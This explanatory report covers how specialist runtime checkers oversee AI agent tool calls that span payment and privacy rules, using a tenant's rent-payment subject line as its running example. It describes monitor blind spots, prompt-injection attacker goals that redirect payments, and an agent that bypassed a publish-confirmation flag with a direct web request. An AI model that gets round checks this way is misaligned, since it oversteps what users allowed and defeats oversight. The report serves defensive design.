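# Overseeing AI agent actions that cross domains with specialist checkers

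## What specialist checkers do and when an action crosses their domains

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading a mailbox, editing a file, booking a flight or paying a bill. Companies that deploy agents put automatic checks between the model and that software to stop a bad step before it takes effect. Many of these checks are specialists. One program applies the rules on payments, another applies the rules on personal data, and a third looks for signs of a cyberattack. This works well when each step falls within one specialist's domain, but some steps fall within several at once, and those are harder to oversee.

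### From a decision to its effect

An agent works in a loop, which *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes as follows. A user makes a request, *u*. At each step *t*, the model produces an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, consisting of some reasoning and a planned tool call. The software runs the call and returns an observation, such as an account balance or an error message, which the model reads before planning the next step. A tool is a function the agent may use, and a tool call names the function and fills in its arguments. Some tools only read information, such as one that lists recent transactions. Others change something outside the model, and these matter most here. In this report, "action" means one step by which an agent affects the world, usually a tool call with stated arguments.

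Between the plan and its execution there is a gap, and a runtime check sits in that gap. In the notation of *ToolSafe* it computes

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*a*<sub>t</sub>, *H*<sub>t</sub>, *u*, *T*)

where *H*<sub>t</sub> is the history of earlier actions and observations, *T* is the description of the available tools, and *y*<sub>t</sub> is a judgment on whether the action is safe to execute. Everything on the right-hand side exists before the call runs. That is why a runtime check can prevent a payment, where an audit can only find it afterwards.

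OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, shows the same gap in a working system. When a tool call needs review, the software records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and saves the state of the run. A person or a program approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from where it paused. But an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output check runs only for the agent that writes the final answer, so the guide tells developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, state the general principle that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits, and that its position also determines what information it can inspect.

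### The rent payment

Suppose a tenant tells her agent that chemotherapy has put her behind on things, and asks it to pay the December rent. The agent makes this call:

`send_money(recipient="<landlord's account>", amount=1200, subject="December rent, late because of chemotherapy", date="2026-12-07")`

The tenant wanted the rent paid, the agent paid the right person, and no attacker was involved. In the payment's subject line, the agent added what a polite person might add. But the landlord now knows that his tenant has cancer, and so may anyone else who reads his bank statement, because the subject line appears there.

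The call falls under two domains, which are areas of rules that each have their own expertise. Payment rules apply because the call transfers money, and privacy rules apply because it discloses someone's health. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that many privacy laws give heightened protection to a special category of sensitive data, which includes health conditions. A cross-domain action is one whose effects fall under the rules of two or more domains.

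The action crosses domains because of the call's arguments. If the subject line had read "December rent", the same tool with the same payee and amount would have disclosed nothing about anyone's health. A company therefore has to check the arguments of each call to find its cross-domain actions, rather than just mark certain tools as dangerous.

Suppose two specialist checkers sit in the gap. Each is a program, model or person that judges actions against the rules of one domain. The payments checker compares the recipient with a list of known payees and the amount with a limit. It permits the payment because the landlord is on the list and 1,200 is under the limit. It may well receive the subject line too, but it has no rule for it.

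The privacy checker watches emails and file uploads, which are the obvious routes by which text leaves an organisation. `send_money` is neither, so the privacy checker never runs. A checker's slice is the part of an action and its context that it can see, and here the privacy checker's slice is empty. Checking the agent's final answer would not help either, because the answer would be something like "I have paid your rent", which is true and discloses nothing.

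### Is the example realistic?

It combines an agent that gives away personal information unprompted with a payment that sends that information out. There is evidence for each part, though from different tests.

The best source on unprompted disclosure is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three models twelve routine office and personal tasks with no attacker present, and ran each task ten times per model in each of two independently built test environments. In one task, the agent wrote welcome emails for new employees from handover files that also contained passwords and health information. In another, it booked a flight with the user's passport and card numbers, then entered the trip in a calendar that other people could see. The institutes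 scored correctness and safe handling of data separately, and some correct runs were unsafe. Depending on the model, the environment and the set of tasks, between 15% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. The clearest example was the delivery-enquiry task, where the agent had to update a customer without revealing suppliers or their prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion every time, but neither had a fully safe run.

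In these simulations, another language model played the user and graded the results, and the scores differed noticeably between the two institutes, so I would not rely on the exact percentages. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because in the rent payment, too, the agent discloses information while completing the task correctly.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set for tool-using agents that includes a payment tool that could serve as a channel. The test set has four simulated workplaces, and its banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same banking part and lists a rent payment among the user tasks. The payment tool takes the same four arguments as the rent example. In the version printed in *Tracking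 Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the subject is a plain string, so the tool accepts any text there.

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which a user asked an agent only how much they had spent on a New Year's gift. The agent also sent 10.99 to an unknown account with the subject "Spotify Premium", which names the music streaming service the user subscribes to. The test had planted this payment as one of the nine attacker goals.

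The paper's commentary on this run calls the payment an unauthorized transfer. A retrained version of the model refused to make it, and its printed reasoning cites the risk of sending money to an unknown recipient. Neither the commentary nor the reasoning mentions that the subject line reveals something about the user to a stranger. The omission makes no difference here, since an ordinary list of known payees would have stopped the transfer anyway. The rent payment is a harder case because the payee is known and the money is owed, so the disclosure is the only thing wrong with it.

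The agent in that run used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a stronger model might well have ignored the planted goal. This limitation matters less because the rent example requires no planted goal, only a tool that accepts free text and an agent with a reason to explain itself.

### Why divide the work at all?

One remedy is a general checker that judges each action against the rules of all domains. TS-Guard, the model that Mou and colleagues trained, is close to this. It reads the request, the history and the proposed call in one pass and rates the call safe, controversial or unsafe. Its designers object, fairly, that systems built from several specialised modules are more complex to deploy. But reading all this context doesn't guarantee that a checker will judge the call against every domain's rules. *ToolSafe* traces unsafe calls to either a malicious user or instructions planted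 by a third party, and the rent payment involves neither.

The argument for specialists is that what counts as acceptable differs between domains, and a single model trained on all of them learns these distinctions less clearly. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission. This is clearly unsafe under rules for agents, but it may not fit any usual definition of harmful content or a cyberattack. The paper's system routes cases among five expert models, and developers can add an expert for a new kind of threat without changing the others. This easier upkeep is at least as strong a reason to use specialists as accuracy, since the accuracy gains over a single well-trained checker were modest.

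In the same work's collection of 32,460 labelled samples, 35.17% of the unsafe examples violated more than one of 15 harm categories. At most that share would need two experts, because each expert covers several related categories and some overlaps fall within one expert's domain. Most of the samples are conversations rather than agent actions, so the share among real tool calls could be quite different. Still, overlap is common enough in this collection that designers should account for it from the start.

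### Who looks, how the answers combine, and who decides

A system with several checkers needs a router, the component that decides which of them review an action. In Mo and colleagues' system, the router is a trained model that reads the input and selects a set of experts. If it selects none, no expert reviews the input and the system returns "safe". *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead. Each expert's definition lists the types of event it reviews and the conditions under which it applies, and all eligible experts run in parallel. The three experts cover planted instructions in what the user writes, planted instructions in what a tool returns, and consequential tool calls that the user's intent does not support. None of them specializes in privacy, although a separate layer can prohibit personal information in the messages that agents send and receive.

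Each checker that runs returns a verdict. Many systems allow only "safe" and "unsafe", and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes how this sends every uncertain case to the user, who learns to approve the alerts without checking them. Its own checker can answer execute, ask or refuse. When several domains are involved, it helps to have four verdicts: permit, deny, not applicable (the action lies outside the checker's domain) and cannot tell. The difference between "permit" and "not applicable" is easy to overlook. When the payments checker permits the rent payment, its verdict covers only the payee and the amount and should not be read as approval of the whole action.

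A combining rule then turns the verdicts into one decision. Kachuee and colleagues use the most restrictive verdict, ranking the options from most to least restrictive as block, ask the user for confirmation, send the agent feedback, and allow. A similar rule, deny-overrides, rejects an action if any checker denies it, no matter how many permit it. Both rules are simple and predictable, but they can only combine the verdicts they receive.

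A builder therefore faces three separate questions: which checkers review an action, how their answers are combined, and who decides when they conflict. The rent payment raises a different problem under each. The privacy checker did not review the payment, and no combining rule could have made up for its absence. If the router had called it and it had denied the payment, deny-overrides would have stopped the payment and kept the diagnosis private, but the rent would have been even later. The payments checker has no authority to weigh a disclosure, and the privacy checker has none to weigh a missed rent payment. Someone who could see both problems might notice that the agent could delete four words from the subject line and send the money.

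## Why an action can pass every check and still be harmful

The rent payment went through because the privacy checker never ran. Calling more checkers would have stopped it, but small changes to the payment produce harms that get past both checkers even when both run on every call. Five different faults can let a harmful action through, and a builder who mistakes one for another will repair the wrong part.

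None of the five needs an attacker or a badly written checker. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe workflows in which every step obeys the policy for that step but the workflow still breaks the company's policy. They argue that more accurate checks on single steps would not help, because no single step determines whether the workflow complies with the company's policy. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports such a case among competing agents, where a monitor of delegated authority missed harm done through an action the agent had permission to take.

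### The right checker never ran

Many rules, including the privacy checker's, apply only to a specific tool or command, so an agent that gets the same result another way doesn't trigger them.

*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example involving a skill for Coda, a document service. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. This one required a confirmation flag on the command that publishes a document. When a user asked the agent to publish a document, the agent tried the command with the flag, but the call failed because the command did not exist. The agent then sent a web request directly to the service, which made the document public without any confirmation.

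Li and colleagues ran harmless requests through 402 skills from a public marketplace and found violations of the skills' own safety rules in 120 of the skills. That count includes cases of ambiguous rules and harmful combinations of safe calls, as well as bypassed safeguards.

The same weakness appears when a company adds new tools but keeps its old rules. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested AgentSpec, a system of hand-written rules that blocks calls aimed at people or accounts the user never authorized. Rules written for the Slack part of the AgentDojo test set blocked every attack there that produced a violating call. Rules written for one part and applied to another caught almost nothing, because they listed the wrong tools and authorized parties.

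Better routing fixes this fault. If the router sends the text of every payment to a privacy checker that forbids health information, the checker stops the rent payment. This works only if the router recognizes the payment. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, point out that the arguments of a narrow tool such as `send_money` show its effect, unlike those of a tool that runs arbitrary Python code. A router that looks only for payment tools could therefore miss a script that pays the rent.

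### A checker ran without a fact it needed

Suppose the company has fixed its router, so the privacy checker now reads every payment text. This time the agent writes "December rent, late because of Dr Okafor's bill". The checker finds a surname and a bill but no mention of illness, so it permits the payment. But the landlord can find out in a minute that Dr Okafor is an oncologist, and infer that the tenant may have cancer.

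The checker had the right rule and would have denied the payment if its input had included the doctor's specialty. The tenant had mentioned the specialty to the agent, but the checker did not have access to that conversation. Calling the checker more often would not help unless its input also included the conversation, or at least the specialty.

Sometimes a check runs before the fact it needs exists. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the check passes and the application goes down the automatic path. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which raises the total to $285,000. The step that produces this new total does not include the check, so the insurer sends out a quote without a manager's review. The insurer can prevent this by running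 the same check again on the final total, just before it commits itself. For a payment, that means checking the exact call that will execute, because an agent may still edit the subject line of a draft.

In other cases the fact existed and somebody removed it. In another of their examples, an application contains five facts that together call for a closer look. It then passes through three summaries, each faithful to the one before. One of them keeps the amount of a loss but omits that the loss is "under investigation". The human reviewer sees only one of the five facts and approves, which is the right decision given the file she has. Reading it more carefully would not have helped, because the other four facts were no longer in it. The repair is to go back to the original application.

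Kurady and colleagues constructed these cases and did not measure how often similar ones occur. Still, the same mechanism applies directly to agents. A company that saves time by giving its checkers a summary of the conversation relies on that summary to keep whatever the checkers will need.

### The harm lies between two checkers

The tenant also pays her clinic, which needs to know what treatment the money is for, so a complete ban on health information in payment texts will not last long. Once the ban is lifted, whether a text is acceptable depends on who receives it.

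Under contextual integrity, a well-known theory of privacy, any flow of information is proper only if it fits the norms of the situation. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that must all fit: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the theory to tool calls. In its example, an agent may properly give a postal address to a delivery service but not include it in a product-support request.

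Specialist checkers that each see one parameter cannot enforce a rule of this kind, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let one checker see only the recipient, and let *A* be the set of recipients it permits. Let the other see only the text, and let *B* be the set of texts it permits. If a payment needs both permits, the payments that pass are

*A* × *B* = {(*r*, *t*) : *r* ∈ *A* and *t* ∈ *B*}

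The company wants to send the diagnosis to the clinic and the rent month to the landlord, so both payees must be in *A* and both texts must be in *B*. But then a payment that sends the diagnosis to the landlord also passes. The company can block that payment only by giving up one of the two it wants. Neither checker has made a mistake, since the landlord is a proper payee and the diagnosis is a proper text for some payments.

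With two recipients, a different rule for combining the checkers' answers can help. The recipient checker answers yes for the clinic and no for the landlord, the text checker answers yes for the diagnosis and no for the rent month, and the system executes the payment when the two answers match. This gets all four combinations right, but the answers are no longer verdicts, because the recipient checker's "no" now just means "the landlord".

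Even this trick fails with a third recipient. Add the tenant's lawyer, who is advising her in a dispute with the landlord, and suppose each recipient may receive only its own text:

| | "Chemotherapy" | "December rent" | "Advice on tenancy dispute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | permit | deny | deny |
| Landlord | deny | permit | deny |
| Lawyer | deny | deny | permit |

The recipient checker has only two possible answers for three recipients, so at least two recipients get the same answer. If these are the landlord and the lawyer, the problem appears when the payment text is about the dispute. The text checker is not given the recipient, so its answer is also the same for both payments. The combining rule therefore has to treat the payments alike, and either blocks the one to the lawyer or lets the landlord read about the dispute. If the clinic shares its answer with one of the others instead,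 the same thing happens with the diagnosis.

This rules out every combining rule that receives only the two yes/no answers, including deny-overrides, weighted votes and a trained model. Adding more possible verdicts helps only up to a certain number of recipients. If *n* recipients may each receive a different text, the recipient checker needs *n* different verdicts, which take log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, rounded up. Four verdicts could separate at most four recipients, and only if the company used them as a code for the recipients. It would be simpler to give the text checker the recipient's identity.

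Control theory has a general version of this problem, in which several supervisors watch one machine and each sees only some of its events. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2016) cites a theorem that, under one way of combining their decisions, two such supervisors can enforce a specification exactly when it satisfies coobservability and two other technical conditions. Roughly, coobservability means that the supervisors' partial views are enough to decide which events to prevent. Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, have the supervisors share observations, which guarantees coobservability by construction.

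For the rent payment, sharing means that at least one checker receives both the recipient and the text, perhaps through an effect record (a structured list of everything the action does), and that someone writes a rule about that combination. Calling the two narrow checkers more reliably would not help, because in the argument above both already run on every payment. Routing helps only if the router can call a checker that receives both the recipient and the text.

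### The harm builds up over several actions

Suppose the company now has such a checker. In October the agent pays the rent with the note "late because of an appointment". In November it writes "late, was at Northgate again", referring to the local cancer clinic, and in December "late, third cycle finished". The checker judges one payment at a time and permits all three, because no single note names an illness. But the landlord can read all three notes on his bank statements and infer that the tenant is probably being treated for cancer.

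Kurady and colleagues describe the same pattern with money. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, for a daily total of $270. To catch this, a company needs a rule about the total and a component that tracks it. Laws against structuring, the splitting of one large transaction into small ones, apply to a series of transactions for this reason. The total also has to be tracked for the right party. If the landlord has two bank accounts and the checker treats them as two recipients, each will appear to have received only part of the total.

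A series of small decisions can also remove a warning. In another insurance example from the same work, a case needs a senior decision if it has three or more material exceptions. The first step finds four. The second merges two records of one address, the third removes a claim as a duplicate, and the fourth classifies a discrepancy as immaterial. That leaves one exception, so the case goes through without a senior decision. Any one of these corrections alone would have left three exceptions and triggered the senior decision. The order of the steps alone determines which correction brings the count below three, so an investigator who looks for the faulty step will not find one.

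*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of failure in a working agent. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure, and ran it 60 times under each of three conditions. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20, a difference well within chance. With a guard that tracked cumulative disclosure and denied any action that went over the limit, it never did, and that guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. Because the task is synthetic and one model produced all the failures, 22 in 60 is not an estimate of how often deployed agents exceed a user's consent. The comparison between the guards is more informative,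 because it shows that checking each action against the declared purpose does not detect when the total disclosed exceeds the limit.

In the rent example, the total depends on what the disclosures mean together, so nobody can calculate it by simple addition. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) gives a language-model judge the history of what a recipient already knows and has it decide whether the new information would complete an improper disclosure. It also instructs the judge that the history does not authorize the new disclosure. Without that instruction, a judge might approve telling the landlord the rest because the landlord already knows about Northgate.

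### Policies for chains of tools

Keeping and judging a full history takes a lot of resources, so some systems reduce it to a few facts. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) attach a policy to each tool. The policy specifies how sensitive the tool's data is, whether that data may leave the company and in which parts of the network the tool may run. Before a session starts, an algorithm combines the policies of all the tools the agent requests, taking the strictest value for each setting. Adding a tool can therefore tighten the combined policy but never loosen it. During the session, the system records the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has touched. This level never goes down, and if the next call would violate the policy because of it, the system ends the session.

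In one of their examples, three tools are allowed to run in network zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively. Every pair has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three, so a company that approved the tools two at a time would miss the conflict.

This approach blocks a large share of combinations. With a catalog of 16 policies, the default mode rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which lets tools handle data above their usual clearance, rejected 42.5% and 60.5%. Nobody had labelled which combinations were harmful, so these figures are not detection rates. They also depend heavily on how a company classifies its tools. In this catalog, the policy for sending email was incompatible with every other policy. Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a company can notice and repair a wrongly blocked chain but cannot take back a leak.

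That is a fair argument for a session that handles trade secrets, but less persuasive for the tenant. If her agent opens a letter from the clinic that the system has marked as confidential and not for transmission, the system would block any outbound payment from then on, even one whose subject is just "December rent". It tracks what the agent has read but cannot determine whether the payment reveals any of it.

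*Sapien* uses a separate model to turn the user's request into a policy on sequences of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, if the user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount found in that list. Assuming an attacker in full control of the agent, Tiffany and colleagues found that the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks.

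On both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, usually text that the agent writes, such as the body of a message or the subject line of a payment. *Sapien* can use a language model to judge such text, but the analysis assumed that the model was fooled every time, so a company that faces no attacker might do better than these figures suggest.

Other systems offer related rules. *VIGIL* (2026) checks the whole run, so a company can require one step before another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tracks where data came from, even when it passes between agents. All such rules need a trustworthy record of the run, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliable information about where data came from as a prerequisite for them.

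### Predicting the harmful step

A monitor that knows how runs usually develop might intervene before the harmful step. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, describe an agent's situation by the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn this description into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". From 285 recorded runs, they estimated how often an agent at each level moves to each other level in one step. If *P* is the resulting 5 × 5 table of probabilities, the chance that an agent at level *i* reaches "violated" within *h* steps is

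[*P*<sup>h</sup>]<sub>i, violated</sub>

In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, but in system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% whatever the agent's level.

On 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe ones. A language model that judged each step by itself caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms. Given the three most recent actions as well, it caught 22 and raised 16, so the added context mostly made it flag more runs, whether or not they were safe.

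This comparison favours the monitor. Most of the labels are based on tool names and the sensitivity of files, and they don't reflect whether an agent removed the sensitive parts of a message before sending it. A judge that correctly passed a cleaned-up email would therefore be marked as missing a violation, while the monitor uses the same kind of labels that determine the score. All 100 runs in the communication category count as violations, which suggests that some of them were harmless. For the rent payment, such a monitor could warn that an agent with medical information is about to use an outbound tool. It could not distinguish a harmless subject line from a harmful one, so its warning is better used to trigger a closer check than to block the payment.

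### The harm shows only when two runs are compared

In the last variant, the subject line is only "December rent". The tenant has let the agent choose any payment date from the 5th to the 9th and look at her bank balance to decide. Her calendar shows chemotherapy on the 7th, and the agent pays on the 8th. In a hypothetical second run, the only change is that the appointment on the 7th is with a dentist, and the agent pays on the 7th.

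The tenant had allowed both payment dates, but the choice between them depends on her treatment, and she never agreed to that. Over enough months, a curious landlord might notice a pattern. An inspector who examines either payment alone will find nothing wrong, because neither reveals anything by itself.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* focuses on actions that pass every check and are still harmful. Its example is an assistant that may tell colleagues when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where that same busy slot is a confidential interview.

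For a run *t*, Pandey and colleagues write low(*t*) for the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs, hi(*t*) for the sensitive context the agent may read, and obs(*t*) for what it discloses. A function *D* picks out the part of the context that the purpose allows the agent to use, here the bank balance. A function α picks out the part of the disclosure that matters to the policy, here the recipient, amount, date and text. A set of runs obeys the purpose rule if, for every two runs *t* and *t*′ in it,

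low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)) ⇒ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′))

If everything the agent may use is the same in two runs, both runs must disclose the same information. The two rent payments break this rule because the balance is the same in both but the date differs.

The main theorem is that a monitor which inspects one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. A single run can only be compared with itself, and it agrees with itself, so on its own it obeys the rule. Any alarm on it would therefore be false, which means that a monitor that never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm, however intelligent it is. Violations are possible only when the agent has some freedom left, however. If the tenant had told the agent to pay on the first day her balance allowed, the balance would fix the date and the treatment could not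 affect it.

The theorem covers only monitors that never raise false alarms, and real monitors raise them all the time. A monitor that checks single runs could stop the leak by blocking every disclosure once the agent has read the calendar, but it would also block many proper payments. A company that wants to detect these violations has to accept such false alarms, compare runs live, or audit the agent offline with varied contexts. Because language models are partly random, two runs may differ by chance, and no finite number of runs can detect violations with certainty for every possible agent.

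Pandey and colleagues also arranged monitors on a ladder by what they can observe. Each step adds something to the steps before it and brings one more class of failure within reach:

| Step | What the monitor can newly observe | What it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | nothing beyond the action | none of the eight classes |
| P1 | an approximation of the user's intent | actions outside the task |
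| P2 | labels on data and purpose | labelled purpose violations |
| P3 | where data came from | data from disallowed sources |
| P4 | consent for each action | a single disclosure beyond consent |
| P5 | delegated authority | use of authority that nobody has revalidated |
| P5+ | running totals | disclosures that exceed consent together |
| P6 | transfers between domains | labelled data that reaches an outlet, with some false alarms |
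| P7 | other runs for the same purpose | disclosures that depend on unauthorized context |

They placed six existing safeguards on this ladder. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, reached P6, and none reached P7. They judged the safeguards by their published designs and did not run them, so the placements are upper bounds on what each design could catch, and a bug could make any of the safeguards do worse.

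To test whether real models have the same blind spot, the team showed nine of them the scheduling runs one step at a time, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. Eight models blocked the harmful runs in 0 of 30 cases. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked 3 of 30, but it also blocked 1 of 30 harmless controls, so its few blocks look like general caution. All nine blocked an openly improper message every time, so general leniency does not explain the misses. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the problem in 30 of 30 cases. Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in only 17, so a side-by-side comparison helps but does not guarantee that a model will notice the problem.

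Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak in this way in any of 80 test episodes, which puts its rate on this task below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The first analysis had reported a leak, but the raw outputs showed that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions and that the analysis software had reacted to a difference in wording. A company that compares runs will face the same problem unless it decides beforehand which differences matter.

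The experiments use small, synthetic tasks, and the nine models acted as judges rather than agents. These limits affect the measurements but not the theorem, so the danger is certain in principle, but its size in practice is unknown.

*CascadeLedger* (2026) describes a workable way to make the comparison, developed for systems that pass a request between several models. The auditor replays a run with the same request, visible information and random seed, but changes one hidden input and looks for the first action that differs. In the tenant's case, the auditor would replace the chemotherapy with a dentist's appointment in a copy of her calendar and check whether the payment changes. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) finds that detecting such properties depends on being able to replay the run, not on how capable the monitor is. It includes fairness tests such as "would this applicant have received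 the same answer in another group?" in this category.

Prevention can be simpler than detection. If the component that chooses the payment date receives the bank balance but not the calendar, the date cannot depend on the treatment. Pandey and colleagues note that withholding information this way requires an extra execution and also prevents the agent from putting it to good use. For example, the tenant might have liked her agent to keep payments away from treatment days.

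### Finding the fault after an incident

Someone with a log of a harmful action can find the fault by changing one thing at a time. The first step is to run every checker on the logged call, each with its usual slice. If one of them now denies the call, the fault was in the router, and better routing will fix it.

If all the checkers permit the call, the next step is to give each one the whole call and the conversation behind it, without changing its rules. If a checker now denies the call, it previously lacked a fact, and the company has to change what that checker receives but not the router. If they all still permit the call, the company can look for a rule that covers the harmful combination, such as sending this text to this recipient. Often there is none, because each team wrote rules for its own part. Someone then has to write the rule and give one checker both facts.

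If an action looks harmless even to a person who knows everything about it, the cause of the harm lies outside the action. Adding the recipient's history will reveal harm that has built up over time. If the history shows nothing, the next test is to replay the run with one sensitive fact changed. Each test needs several repetitions because model-based checkers can give different answers to the same input.

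An incident can have more than one fault. The original rent payment fails the first test, but a company that closes the case after repairing its router may miss a second fault. If its privacy checker sees only the text, and permits diagnoses because the clinic needs them, the January rent payment can carry the same message to the landlord even with both checkers running.

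## Dividing duties among checkers, and how banks do it

When no rule covers a harmful combination, the cause is usually a decision someone made before any checker ran. In the rent example, the company made no team responsible for the text of a payment. Banks have divided payment review among specialists for decades, and directors, regulators and prosecutors have described in detail how that division fails.

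### One payment, five departments

Suppose the rent goes through a US bank with five specialist departments. Banks differ in the details, but the work typically divides like this:

| Department | Question its staff ask | What they see | When they act | Can they stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Did the customer really want this payment? | Login, device, amount, past payees | Before the money moves | Yes |
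| Sanctions | Is anyone involved on a government list? | Names, countries, often the free text | Before the money moves | Yes, and for a listed party they must |
| Anti-money-laundering | Does this fit what we know about the customer and the source of the money? | Months of transactions, the customer's profile | Mostly afterwards | Rarely, but they can report it or have the account closed |
| Privacy | May we use this information or pass it on? | Systems, contracts and complaints, seldom single payments | Before a system goes live, or after a complaint | Hardly ever |
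| Cybersecurity | Has somebody broken into the account or our systems? | Network logs, internet addresses, traces of malicious software | All the time | Indirectly, by cutting off a session |

The fraud software finds a familiar payee and an ordinary amount, so it lets the payment through. The sanctions software finds no listed name. It may well have scanned the subject line for sanctioned people and places, but it has no rule for the word "chemotherapy". Later, the anti-money-laundering system adds the payment to the tenant's history, where it looks like every other month's rent, and the privacy staff never see the payment.

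The bank's division of work is defensible because customers normally write their own payment notes, and a tenant who wants to tell her landlord about her illness is free to do so. That assumption fails when an agent writes the note for her. A company that turned the five departments into five software checkers would copy the same assumption.

The anti-money-laundering department also has much longer deadlines than the others. The federal rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR, requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts behind it, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and filing it does not stop the payment. The duty covers suspicious transactions of at least $5,000, individually or combined. Four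 rent payments of $1,200 fall below that threshold, but a fifth brings the total to $6,000. If the payments were suspicious, somebody would have to add them up to see that the bank must report them.

### Where to draw the boundaries

A builder can avoid the gap in the privacy column by assigning effects to checkers instead of tools. For example, a privacy team could check any action that reveals information about a person to somebody else, rather than just emails. This would cover information that leaves through payments, calendars and file names, as well as through any tool the company adds later.

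Each effect then needs an owner, a person or team who writes the rule, makes sure the checker gets the facts it needs to apply the rule, and is accountable for any harm the checker misses. The checker can be software, but the owner should be human, because someone has to notice when a rule is wrong and have the authority to change it. One owner may have several checkers, but if an effect has two owners, someone must decide which of them acts.

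A boundary between checkers is in the wrong place if it separates two facts that one rule needs. As the example of the clinic, the landlord and the lawyer showed, nobody can decide whether a text is proper without knowing who will receive it. One team must therefore decide whether a text may go to a particular person, and the privacy team is the natural choice, even though the recipient looks like a fact about payments. The payments team still decides whether money may go to that recipient.

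Adding domains creates more pairs to examine, because the checkers for any two domains can both miss a harmful combination of actions that spans them. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* domains, so five domains have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Not every pair will matter in practice, but somebody has to look at each one to find out. This is a good reason to start with a few broad domains and split one only when its rules need different expertise.

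### Three lines and separate duties

Banks also divide responsibility by how close people are to the business. In the three lines model, the first line is the business, which opens the accounts, makes the payments and is responsible for the risks it takes. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who set limits and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, tests whether the other two do their jobs and reports to the board. The model protects against people judging their own work, especially when their pay depends on the result.

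Separation of duties splits a single transaction between people. One clerk adds a new payee and another releases the money, so neither can pay a new payee alone. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and the second clerk has a chance to catch an honest mistake.

Both ideas apply directly to agents. If the agent can add names to the payments checker's list of known payees, it holds both jobs and the check provides little protection. A product team whose success depends on how many tasks the agent completes should not set the threshold at which a checker refuses an action.

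Neither arrangement helps when nobody has a rule that covers the harm. If three lines of staff reviewed the rent payment one after another but looked only at payees and amounts, all three would approve it.

### What each department knew at Wells Fargo

The best-documented failure of this kind was at Wells Fargo, a large US bank. Employees in its retail arm, the Community Bank, opened accounts and issued cards without customers' consent to meet sales targets. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank fired about 5,300 people for such practices. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents, attributes the misconduct mainly to the sales targets and the pressure behind them. It also examines why the departments that were supposed to catch such problems had not grasped the scale of this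 one, and finds that several had taken a narrow "transactional" approach. Staff dealt with the complaint or lawsuit in front of them, and nobody put the cases together.

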